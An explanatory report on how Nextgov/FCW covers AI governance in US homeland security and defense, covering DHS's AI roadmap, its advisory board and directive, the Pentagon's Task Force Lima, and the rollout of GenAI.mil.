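# Nextgov/FCW's reporting on AI governance in US homeland security and defense

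## What is Nextgov/FCW, and how does it cover AI in the security agencies?

Nextgov/FCW is a trade news site that covers technology in the US federal government, including cybersecurity, purchasing, AI, and the laws and policies around them. Its readers are mostly the federal officials who run that technology and the contractors who sell it. GovExec, a media and marketing company in the Washington area, owns the site. It took its present name in 2023, when GovExec merged two older publications. Since then it has covered the government's attempts to write rules for AI at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

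Federal Computer Week (FCW) began in 1987 as a print weekly on the business of federal computing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *About* page. Nextgov started in 2008, and Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider write in *Combining FCW and Nextgov* that the two were "direct competitors" for thirteen years. The rivalry ended in September 2021, when GovExec, which already owned Nextgov, bought FCW from 1105 Media along with several sister titles, the Federal 100 awards event and a marketing-services business. Washington Technology, one of those sister titles, reported in *We're part of another GovExec media buy* that the purchase was GovExec's eighth acquisition since December 2020.

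At first GovExec kept both publications, with Nextgov covering emerging technology and FCW covering procurement, policy and the business side. Less than two years later, in May 2023, Konkel and colleagues, who ran the two newsrooms and the GovExec division above them, announced the merger. They argued that federal projects now mixed technology, policy, personnel, procurement and politics, and that splitting the audience did not serve "our readers or our customers". AI fits that argument well, since a Pentagon chatbot is a new technology, a purchase and a policy problem. Washington Technology stayed separate and kept its focus on contractors, as it explained in *NextGov, FCW to combine editorial operations*.

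### The owner and its business

The "customers" in the editors' note are largely advertisers and sponsors. When GovExec bought the group that included FCW, Washington Technology was the group's only title that sold subscriptions, so FCW had to get its money elsewhere.

The private-equity firm Growth Catalyst Partners bought a controlling stake in GovExec from Atlantic Media in March 2020, according to GovExec's *Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group* (2020). David Bradley, who had owned the business since 1997, remained an investor and board member. Growth Catalyst Partners' *Portfolio* page still listed GovExec in June 2026, but the firm also reports two sales in 2026 without naming the companies, so the ownership is worth rechecking.

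GovExec describes itself as "the leading intelligence and engagement platform for companies serving the public sector" and claims to reach more than 4 million government decision-makers. A company press release from February 2026 puts the figure at 3.3 million a month. Both figures cover the whole group and come from people selling access to it. In early 2025, GovExec's *More government connections. Less spend* offered advertisers half off the sponsorship of breaking-news alerts, including Nextgov/FCW's. Another package included eight seats at an awards gala, at a table with a Federal 100 winner. A third included at least 300 "government leads" (contact details of possible buyers) from an event's registration list. GovExec's *2023 Editorial Calendars* promised at least 150 leads for an e-book from Nextgov or FCW.

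Some of GovExec's advertising appears close to the news. Its *2024 Editorial Calendar* prints "SOLD" beside a Nextgov/FCW magazine feature on the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a Washington Technology breakfast on doing business with DHS. GovExec does not explain the word, but it presumably means that a sponsor had bought the advertising around the item. Sponsors can also pay for whole articles. GovExec's *Custom Content Native Article Flyer* offers a piece of 500 to 800 words with "placement in editorial news river", which puts it among the reporters' own stories. Rose (2025), a GovExec vice president, made the sales case in *Make News, Not Noise* that content on a trusted news site benefits from a "halo effect". Rose assumed that such pieces carry a "sponsored" label, which readers can look for.

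GovExec formally separates sales from editing at Nextgov/FCW. When it appointed Andrew Werner as publisher for federal technology, he was to lead sales for the Nextgov and FCW brands, while the editors ran the coverage. The separation is less clear at the senior level, where GovExec's editor-in-chief, Frank Konkel, also became an executive vice president for strategy in February 2026, with a part in shaping the company's "enterprise growth agenda".

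All this could put pressure on coverage, because a company that needs officials to speak at its events and contractors in its audience has reasons to stay on good terms with both. That isn't evidence of bias, and nothing in GovExec's sales material shows a sponsor ordering, changing or stopping a news story. On the other side, GovExec (2026) reported that Nextgov/FCW had won a Neal Award, a prize for business journalism, for a series on AI-based suicide prevention at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Its sister site Defense One shared an award for editorial integrity with seven other newsrooms for their response to new Pentagon restrictions on the press.

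### The agencies and their rules

DHS is the cabinet department for borders, immigration, disaster response and civilian cybersecurity. Its staff use AI, and it also helps protect critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI. Critical infrastructure means the 16 sectors, such as power, water and transport, whose failure would endanger the country. In April 2024 DHS set up an advisory committee, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, to advise on this protective work.

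The Pentagon office that matters most for this coverage is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Department of Defense (DOD) created it in June 2022 to integrate AI across the military, as the law firm Wiley explained in *DOD Devotes Resources to Responsible Adoption of Generative AI* (2023). From August 2023 to December 2024, the CDAO ran Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

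Much of the early AI activity at DHS stems from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it, as President Trump did with this one in January 2025. While in force, the order gave agencies a long list of tasks. DHS organized its first AI roadmap around three lines of effort from the order, according to Washington Technology's *DHS unveils new AI roadmap* (2024). Government Technology's *DHS Unveils Artificial Intelligence Road Map, Pilots* treats the order as the most notable federal action before the roadmap.

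National security systems have their own rules. The term comes from federal information-security law and roughly covers computer systems for intelligence, code-breaking, military command and weapons, plus systems that hold classified information. Most federal AI falls under rules from the White House budget office, which require agencies to publish lists of their use cases, meaning the specific tasks for which they use or want to use AI. An intelligence agency could hardly publish a full list. Congress has also long kept these systems largely outside the budget office's authority over computer security.

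Presidents have dealt with AI in national security systems by separate memorandum. In October 2024, Biden signed the memorandum that Executive Order 14110 had called for. Trump replaced it with a new directive in June 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the directive tells agencies to speed up adoption and drops some Biden-era restrictions. Which rules apply depends on the system rather than the agency, which is easy to miss in news stories organized by agency. The Pentagon's payroll software is an ordinary federal system, while a classified intelligence database at DHS is a national security system.

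### How one story travels

Trump signed the 2026 memorandum on Friday, June 5. By the following Monday, Defense One had published David DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). That page's code lists a Nextgov address as the original, which is how publishers tell search engines where a duplicate comes from. Government Executive also ran the story under almost the same headline, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), so the three copies count as one source for fact-checking.

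The summary line under the headline did change, which could give readers skimming the two sites different impressions of the story. Defense One's summary covered only the plan for the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with companies that make frontier (the most advanced) AI. Government Executive's also mentioned the partnerships, but most of it was about guarding the models, and the data centers that power them, from foreign adversaries.

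The difference is probably because each GovExec title has its own executive editor. Neither line is wrong. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) began with a different point, faster adoption. MeriTalk, a competing trade site, mentioned the memorandum's language against unlawful surveillance in its opening sentence, while DiMolfetta's story mentioned it in the fourth paragraph.

A story from July 2024 shows the same practice with a bigger change of headline. Defense One ran it as *The Pentagon's generative-AI task force is trying to answer a lot of questions* (2024), and Washington Technology, another sister site, ran it as *DOD's generative AI task force will help set guardrails for broader use* (2024). Editors made small changes to the wording, but both copies are missing a space after the same full stop in the middle of a quotation.

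DiMolfetta has the byline on Nextgov/FCW's 2026 memorandum story. Natalie Alms, another staff reporter, also covers technology in government. A George Mason University list of press coverage from September 2025 credits her with a piece in Washington Technology, so a reporter's byline can also appear on another GovExec site. Jessie Bur is Nextgov/FCW's executive editor. The main rivals are FedScoop, which covers federal technology, and its sister site DefenseScoop, which covers the military. A different company owns them, so a matching report from either is stronger confirmation than another GovExec copy, unless both newsrooms worked from the same press release.

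### What the stories rest on

Reporters on this beat draw on official documents, officials' remarks at public events, and statements or information they obtain themselves. Many stories combine these sources.

Documents are the easiest sources to check. Washington Technology's report on the DHS roadmap took every quotation from the roadmap, its opening letter or the department's press release, so anyone can compare the story with the originals. But these sources give DHS's own view of its work. The department's secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, and its chief information officer, Eric Hysen, called the roadmap the "most detailed AI plan put forward by a ...", and the story quotes nobody outside the government who might have disputed that.

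Officials speak more freely at public events, which can make their remarks more informative. Nextgov/FCW's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024) draws on a presentation by Navy Captain Manuel Xavier Lugo, the head of Task Force Lima. Lugo worried about an AI email summary that leaves out the one message about a meeting with the boss, the kind of detail press releases seldom contain. However, the CDAO, the office under discussion, organized the symposium where he spoke. Any figure given on stage is also only the speaker's claim until someone finds a document that supports it.

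Later stories also reuse remarks from events. The July 2024 story drew mainly on a talk by the CDAO's chief, Radha Plumb, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Defense One's version ended with a line from Lugo's February presentation about needing a "transition plan". The reporter dated the remark correctly, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a response to Plumb's talk.

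Lugo also appears in the other two kinds of material. The CDAO's own website quoted him, in the language of a prepared statement, on "reducing duplication, and providing enabling AI scaffolding". In an interview with DefenseScoop, he described how the task force worked, with one phase for learning what the military wanted, one for accelerating projects and one for guidance. DefenseScoop later asked him and a colleague about experiments. An interviewer can choose the subject and press for an answer, which a reporter in the audience at a conference often can't. Emailed statements and leaked documents belong in the same group as interviews. A leaked document can reveal what an agency would rather keep quiet, but an emailed statement may be no franker than a press release. Readers usually can't check the original interview, statement or document, so they have to trust the reporter's account.

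## How did DHS set out to govern AI, and what is left of that effort?

DHS announced its first AI roadmap on March 18, 2024, according to the law firm Akin's *DHS Unveils Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*. Over the next ten months, the department set up an advisory board, published two sets of guidance for critical infrastructure and wrote a directive on its own use of AI. Only the directive is clearly still in force, and since September 2026 the department's chief AI officer has been able to waive any part of it.

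### The roadmap and its pilots

The roadmap had three lines of effort, according to a Nextgov/FCW story that Washington Technology also ran: use AI responsibly while protecting civil liberties; promote AI safety and security nationally, particularly in critical infrastructure; and try to lead in buying and developing AI through partnerships with other agencies and companies. DHS also planned three pilots of generative AI.

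At US Citizenship and Immigration Services, large language models (the systems behind chatbots) would help train the officers who interview refugees and asylum seekers. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would use generative AI to help local governments draft hazard mitigation plans, which set out how to reduce damage from floods, storms and other disasters. According to FEMA, local governments need an approved plan to qualify for some federal assistance. Homeland Security Investigations, a law enforcement arm of DHS, would use the models to search and summarize case files, partly to help detect fentanyl and combat child sexual exploitation.

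The story, which relies entirely on official sources, doesn't name the companies involved. FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects* listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as partners and Microsoft, Google and Amazon as cloud providers. The omission looks more important in hindsight because a month later executives from five of those six companies joined the board that advised DHS on AI safety.

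By October 2024 DHS had tested all three pilots, according to Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order* (2024). The immigration pilot received the most praise. Officers found the tool easy to use, and even the models' tendency to make things up was useful, since real interviews pass through interpreters and get muddled. "I also want them to hallucinate," said Michael Boyce, who ran the department's team of AI specialists. Homeland Security Investigations concluded that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, gave it the flexibility to experiment. FEMA concluded, more generally, that users need to understand AI and give feedback before an agency builds it into a process. DHS described the pilots as "successfully tested," but the story gives no measured results, such as hours saved or plans approved.

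Mayorkas said in November 2024 that DHS was integrating the pilots' successes into its operations. In January 2025 the department used the experience to produce a playbook for other public bodies. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* (2025) listed seven lessons from it, including securing support from top leaders and checking existing technical tools before deployment. A January 2026 Nextgov/FCW story on the department's AI inventory doesn't mention the three pilots, and it's unclear whether any of them is still in use.

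The roadmap story also mentioned a plan to hire 50 or more specialists for an "AI Corps" that would work across the department. DHS had 31 by the end of October 2024. In a March 2026 update to *DHS Launches AI Corps with First 10 Expert Hires*, Werner (2024) wrote that staff cuts had effectively disbanded the corps as a central unit. This secondhand account, published on a company's blog, needs confirmation.

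### The board

In Executive Order 14110, President Biden instructed the secretary of homeland security to create an AI safety board. To establish it, the department also relied on section 871(a) of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which covers the secretary's advisory committees. Secretary Mayorkas exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that normally requires such committees to announce their meetings and open them to the public. The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) attributes the exemption to "the sensitive nature of the subject matter".

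The board's only role was to advise the secretary on the security and resilience of critical infrastructure as its operators adopted AI. It could have up to 35 members, each serving two years, plus the secretary as a non-voting chair. All the members were "representative members" rather than special government employees. In federal practice, representatives speak for an outside interest, such as a company or an industry, and are not subject to the conflict-of-interest laws for government employees.

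The board had 22 members when DHS announced it on April 26, 2024. Ten ran technology companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, IBM, Adobe, Cisco, AMD and Amazon's cloud business. Three more ran Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and Northrop Grumman. The rest included Maryland's governor, Seattle's mayor, the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and the civil rights leader Maya Wiley. None of the 13 company heads ran a water or electric utility, even though the board's subject was critical infrastructure.

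The technology executives on the board drew immediate criticism. Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote that "foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement", according to Creative Collaboration's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board* (2024), a repost of an Ars Technica article. In ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, argued that most of the AI developers on the board sold closed models, so they would profit if the board advised against open-source ones "for 'safety reasons'".

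Mayorkas replied that the members understood their task. "This is not a mission that is about business development," he said, in a Wall Street Journal quotation in Biometric Update's *DHS forms new board to advise on AI deployments in critical infrastructure*. He also argued that DHS needed the people building such a powerful tool. He told reporters that he had picked the members personally and had "no hesitation" about Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*. He left out social media companies because he thought their business was outside the board's focus.

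That is a fair case for consulting the companies, but it doesn't really answer Thacker's worry about incentives. An executive can take the mission seriously and still find it easy to believe that a competitor's product is unsafe. There is little sign that this happened, though. Summaries of the board's main product by two law firms, Alston & Bird and Morrison Foerster, don't mention any advice against open-source models.

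The board first met in early May. Afterward Mayorkas told a security conference that members regarded civil rights and civil liberties as "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*. Because the board was exempt from the 1972 law, outsiders depended largely on accounts like his.

### Two sets of guidance for infrastructure

DHS issued its first guidelines for infrastructure owners on April 29, 2024, three days after announcing the board and before the board had met. The Department of Homeland Security (2024) credited the work to its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sorted the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install AI.

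Water companies show how these differ, since some already use AI to predict pipe failures, according to a news article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Hackers might use a language model to find weaknesses in a water company's network, or tamper with the company's sensor readings so that the forecasting model misses a failing main. Even without hackers, a model trained on old iron pipes might be bad at predicting failures in plastic ones. Attacks on water systems were already happening. Biometric Update cited a Nextgov report from that April about a breach at a water treatment facility in the American Southwest, with suspected links to Russian state-backed hackers, though it didn't suggest that they had used AI.

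The guidelines recommend four steps, which DHS took from a risk framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. ADMIN Magazine's *DHS Releases New Guidelines for Securing Critical Infrastructure* (2024) summarized them:

- Govern: build an organization that takes AI risk seriously.
- Map: work out where the organization uses AI and what could go wrong there.
- Measure: find repeatable ways to assess and track those risks.
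- Manage: decide which risks matter most and act on them.

All of this is advice to the owner of the infrastructure. But a water company that rents its forecasting model can't inspect everything the supplier did. The second document, the Roles and Responsibilities Framework of November 14, 2024, dealt with this by giving voluntary duties to five groups, including the suppliers. DHS wrote it in consultation with the board. Summaries by the law firms Alston & Bird and Morrison Foerster (2025), and passages that Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* quoted, suggest that the duties for the pipe model would fall roughly like this:

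- The cloud provider that runs the model scans its systems for vulnerabilities, encrypts the water company's data and has a backup plan for outages. It also gives the company a clear way to report suspicious activity.
- The AI developer tests the model in normal conditions and in unusual ones, such as a sudden freeze. It gives the water company enough information to judge the risks for itself, and it supports outside assessments if the model is especially risky.
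- The water company keeps a person involved in decisions that could do harm, such as leaving a suspect main in service. It secures its own computer systems, brings senior managers into key decisions and is open with the public about its use of AI.
- Civil society, which covers nonprofits, universities and labor unions, works with developers on standards that a utility could easily adopt. It also explains the risks to policymakers and the public.
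- The public sector funds responsible uses of AI, protects people's rights through law and helps the public in an emergency. It also avoids discriminatory uses, so a city might check that the forecasts don't keep steering repair crews away from poor neighborhoods.

The groups can overlap. Many American water systems belong to cities, and the framework counts government-controlled entities as part of the public sector, so one utility could have two sets of duties, though it could ignore both. Morrison Foerster contrasted the framework with the European Union's AI Act, under which high-risk AI for critical infrastructure must meet legal requirements before it goes on the market. Within a week, Zupan (2024) alerted members of WaterISAC, the water sector's body for sharing security information, to the framework in *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI*, but that doesn't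 show that any utility adopted it.

Nextgov/FCW's story on the framework also ran on its sister site Defense One, as *DHS releases guidance for AI in critical infrastructure* (2024). It correctly lists the five groups and the five areas of duty (secure environments, responsible design, data governance, safe deployment and monitoring), and it notes that the framework is voluntary. It omits the three kinds of risk and gives sample duties only for developers and infrastructure owners. It also calls the board "internal", which is misleading because most of the members are outside executives. The story again quotes only Mayorkas.

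Relying on Mayorkas affected how the story treated regulation. He told reporters that wide adoption of the framework could "ward off precipitous regulation", and readers could easily conclude that DHS was offering the framework as a substitute for law. Federal News Network went to the document and found that it encourages agencies to use laws and regulations to advance AI standards. "Laws and regulations should protect individuals' fundamental rights," one passage begins. DHS could consistently want good rules and oppose hasty ones, but Nextgov/FCW reported only the opposition to hasty ones.

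### The dismissals and the end of the board

On January 20, 2025, President Trump's first day back in office, acting Secretary of Homeland Security Benjamine Huffman dismissed every member of the department's outside advisory committees. In an internal memo first reported by NPR, he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and told the outgoing members that they could reapply. Education Week (2025) found that the order had ended a school safety board, whose members included parents of children who died in school shootings, three months after its first meeting.

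Defense One's version, *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’*, focused on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigates major hacks, and didn't mention the AI board. The cyber board was then examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had penetrated American and foreign telecom companies. Nextgov/FCW obtained a statement from Representative Mark Green, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees DHS. Green said the new leadership "should have the opportunity to decide the future of the Board", whether by appointing new members, reviewing its structure or finding a better way to examine intrusions. The statement was useful reporting because it showed that he wasn't going to fight the dismissals.

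The AI board now had no members, but it still existed on paper until March 7, 2025, when the new secretary terminated it along with seven other bodies. It had lasted less than eleven months. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on March 13. The other terminated bodies included the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where the government and infrastructure companies consulted each other, and a committee on data privacy. The Cyber Safety Review Board had lost its members in January but isn't on the list, so removing its members did not amount to abolishing it.

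The framework's status is less clear, since DHS doesn't appear to have either withdrawn or reaffirmed it. CISA's *Partner AI Publications* page lists it among DHS publications, but the page is undated and a listing isn't an endorsement. Mayorkas had predicted in November that the framework "will endure", because all 23 people then on the board supported it and would promote it in their industries. It has since lost both that board and the executive order behind it. The framework was always voluntary and never had legal force. Companies can still follow it, and Morrison Foerster thought in January 2025 that it might become an industry standard with or without the government's help.

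### The department's rules for its own AI

DHS began setting rules for its own AI in 2023. Mayorkas issued a policy statement that August, and the next month the department named its chief information officer, Eric Hysen, its first chief AI officer, as Nextgov/FCW's *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies* (2023) reported. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the department replaced the policy statement with Directive 139-08.

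The directive bans several uses of AI, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. Staff may not use AI output as the sole basis for law enforcement actions, civil enforcement actions or denials of government benefits. They may not use AI to profile or discriminate improperly on grounds such as race, religion, disability or predictions of future behavior. They also may not conduct "unlawful or improper" large-scale monitoring or tracking of people, or share data with outsiders who would use it illegally or against government policy.

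These bans are narrower than they first appear. DHS can still rely heavily on AI in deciding to arrest someone, as long as something else also supports the arrest. Unlawful surveillance was already prohibited, so the surveillance ban adds something only where a practice is legal but improper, and somebody at DHS has to decide what counts as improper.

DHS took a related directive, on face recognition, off its website in February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website* (2025), which relied on reporting by Wired. The public lost an easy way to check the rule, though removing it from the website doesn't by itself revoke it.

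Meanwhile the department's use of AI grew. DHS listed 238 use cases for 2025, up from 158 active ones in its December 2024 inventory, though the two lists may count differently. Of the 238, 86 were for law enforcement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS classed 35 of those 86 as "high impact", meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had 51 use cases of all kinds, nearly double its 2024 total. Agencies compile these lists themselves, and in February 2025 the department's inspector general found that DHS had initially left out 66 use cases, including ICE's face recognition system.

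DHS revised Directive 139-08 in September 2026 and quietly released it in October. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, compared it with the 2025 text for FedScoop and found most of it unchanged, including the ban on improper mass surveillance. References to equity and underserved communities were removed or changed. The chief privacy officer, who previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, now has to ensure only that it "complies" with them. DHS must also share its custom code and AI models across the government and publish AI code as open source. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought this could improve transparency but worried that one office would adopt a model that another had reviewed for a quite different mission.

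The most contentious change lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibited uses. A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy", so the officer can't authorize something illegal. The officer can still authorize practices that are lawful but improper, which are the only ones the directive's surveillance ban prohibited that the law didn't already. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Bowman said. He pointed out that the privacy and civil rights offices don't independently review waivers, that DHS needn't tell Congress or the public about them, and that they never expire. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, expected that any competent chief AI officer could write a justification that explained away conflicts with other policies.

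Their concern had a concrete basis in a $125 million contract that ICE awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services in September. The services would make it possible to monitor a million people and flag potentially criminal behavior in advance. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency's AI was "subject to applicable governance, use-case documentation, and reporting requirements", and that its technology office would assess any AI in the contract for consistency with the revised directive. That assessment wouldn't address the objection, because a use with a waiver would also be consistent with the directive. Wilkinson didn't report that the chief AI officer had issued any waivers, but if Bowman is right about the lack of notice, outsiders may not find out when the officer issues one.

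## What did the Pentagon's generative AI task force find, and what followed it?

In August 2023, the month DHS issued its first policy on its own use of AI, the Pentagon created Task Force Lima to study generative AI. After 16 months, the task force concluded that the technology had many uses in offices and military operations, but that early trials were short of computing power, expertise and suitable rules. The Pentagon then closed the task force and focused on giving AI to as many of its people as possible. By February 2026, its AI website had more than a million users, while its Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorized posts.

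### Why the Pentagon wanted one group

On August 10, 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced the task force to senior leaders in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She told it to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI across the department, and to speed up promising projects while finding ways to limit risks.

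She said she used a single group to get "a unified approach". Different parts of the Pentagon were already developing and researching the technology on their own, and she wanted them to share what they learned. Authority over policy, research, purchasing, intelligence and computer networks was also split among five senior offices, so a chatbot for intelligence analysts could easily involve all of them. The task force would also coordinate the Pentagon's dealings on generative AI with companies, universities, other agencies and foreign partners.

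The task force could only recommend policy, though. It was to pass its lessons to the Responsible AI Working Council, a standing group in which the military services and defense agencies share information. Hicks assigned the council to coordinate the department's generative AI work.

### Two officials in public

By February 2024 the task force had collected more than 180 use cases, Nextgov/FCW reported from Captain Lugo's talk at the CDAO's symposium. Many involved routine office work. Lugo estimated that in about 60% of them, or more than 100, staff wanted only a chatbot to help them get started on bigger projects. The use cases were things people wanted to do with AI, and many may never have had a working tool.

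Lugo's top priority was to balance the convenience of such tools against their "blind spots". He gave the example of an email summary that leaves out a message about a meeting with the boss.

An omission like that is harder to catch than a visible error. If the summary puts the meeting at 3 a.m. or invents a colleague, the reader can notice the mistake and check the original, but a summary that leaves the meeting out looks complete. The only sure way to find the gap is to read the whole inbox, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Accuracy scores can also obscure the problem, since a tool that covers 199 of 200 messages scores 99.5% even if the missing message was the only one that mattered. Lugo also wanted some of the technology to run "in the background without the humans even knowing that it's there", which would make omissions even harder to notice, because people who don't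 know that software has filtered their mail have no reason to look for what's missing.

In the July 2024 story, CDAO chief Radha Plumb said the task force was sending her recommendations, according to Washington Technology's copy. She planned to use them to decide which use cases to try first and what guardrails to set. By guardrails she meant limits within which different parts of the Pentagon could run their own experiments and engage in what she called "responsible risk-taking". The story doesn't give an example of a guardrail. The CDAO did write "Guidelines and Guardrails to inform the Governance of Generative AI", which the Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD 2024* describes as a way to help the department's components spot and address risks.

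Plumb was more specific about infrastructure, saying that generative models need a lot of computing power and therefore energy. The Pentagon had to choose between cloud services and its own machines, and work out how to move data between them. She was discussing the effect on future budgets with the chief information officer. Defense One's version had a question about the total cost under its headline, but neither version included a figure.

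Both stories are based on these public talks and quote nobody outside the Pentagon, so they are better evidence of officials' worries in 2024 than of the task force's findings.

### The task force's own account

The Pentagon closed the task force on December 11, 2024, about two months before its planned 18 months were up. It withheld the full report and released a three-page summary, CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*.

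The summary reported many opportunities for generative AI, but said pilots were already running into "substantial challenges", especially when units tried to expand them. Even the most advanced pilots lacked computing power, which supports Plumb's warning in July. Many depended on leaders who happened to have deep technical knowledge. The Pentagon's purchasing process was suited to hardware and its network approvals were slow, so neither worked well for software that changes every few months. The two news stories had said little about either problem.

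The summary's warnings about the technology itself covered models that make things up, decisions nobody can explain, security weaknesses and a shortage of good tests. The summary told leaders to use generative AI only where it was well suited, and said users should understand its limits before anyone relied on it for safety or security. Lugo's problem of the missing message isn't on the list, although better tests might catch it.

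The summary also doesn't mention the 180 use cases or the 60%, so those figures still come only from Lugo. It reports no pilot results, so readers can't tell how much time any tool saved or how often one failed.

Its main recommendation was to keep running pilots and to remove the obstacles. The Pentagon should:

- give provisional security approval to language models on the main cloud services, and make sure it could license the most advanced ones
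- put testing teams inside the pilots
- buy commercial products where they work, and do its own research only where they fall short of military needs
- teach staff about AI, with guidance in plain language

The summary also addressed the risk that employees would paste sensitive material into public chatbots. It proposed quickly giving them secured alternatives and named two experimental ones, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. Another concern was "classification by aggregation", where separate unclassified facts become classified when a person or model combines them.

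In February, Lugo had said he couldn't call the mission complete until it was clear where the task force's unfinished work would go. The summary listed eight tasks that would continue and described them as spread across several offices. But the CDAO, which would soon lose many of its staff, was to lead all eight, with other offices in support.

Plumb presented the closure as a success. The task force had made such progress, she said in Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*, that the Pentagon created the cell "for actual execution". The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the CDAO ran with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to commercial technology companies, started with $100 million, according to the military technology association AFCEA. It took over 15 areas that the task force had identified, as listed in CDAO's *AI Rapid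 Capabilities Cell*:

- Warfighting (eight): drones and other autonomous systems, the development and testing of weapons, command decisions, the planning of operations, military supply, intelligence, cyber operations, and information operations (efforts to influence what adversaries think).
- Enterprise management (seven): finance, human resources, supply chains, health care information, legal analysis, procurement, and software development and cybersecurity.

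The list includes weapons development, which someone who had read only the February story about chatbots and email might not have expected. A planning tool that omits one report about a minefield makes the same kind of mistake as Lugo's email summary, but the stakes are higher.

### GenAI.mil and the push for speed

Senior leaders and technical staff left the CDAO, the office in charge of this work, in 2025 in what DefenseScoop called an "exodus", and budget documents recorded that its chief technology officer's unit "no longer exists". On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). It had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary.

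Some analysts warned that the extra layer could bury the Pentagon's AI work. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it let the office move "much more quickly". The Pentagon did move quickly on its best-known AI product, but that doesn't show whether oversight suffered.

The website GenAI.mil gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it opened on December 9, 2025, to all three million military, civilian and contractor personnel. The first model was a government version of Google's Gemini, cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that versions of ChatGPT and Grok came later. The site follows much of the task force's advice, since it uses commercial models and gives employees a safer place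 for work they might otherwise paste into a public chatbot.

It is less clear whether the Pentagon prepared its users as the task force had wanted. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on launch day telling personnel to use the site. Workers saw a pop-up on their screens, but some hadn't known the site was coming, and Fortune (2026), citing DefenseScoop, described the rollout as hasty. In the Pentagon's defense, the task force's summary was a year old by then, and the task force had noted in it that the models' abilities and limits were changing fast.

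*Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon counted more than a million unique users of GenAI.mil in the first two months. Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, put the total at 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, a less established source. A unique user may have opened the site only once, so these figures are weak evidence of how useful people found it.

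Michael's favorite example raises Lugo's problem again. According to Fortune (2026), he described loading "all the papers" into an AI tool and having it draft a required report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, so the savings could be large. But if a draft leaves out an important failure, the members of Congress who read it won't have the papers to check it against. Someone at the Pentagon has to do that check, and it isn't clear whether Michael's five hours include it.

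In May 2026 the CDAO created another task force, for GenAI.mil, led by an Air Force captain and an Army captain. While Task Force Lima had studied what the technology could do, the new group had 180 days to put technical experts inside military units and get AI into the units' daily work.

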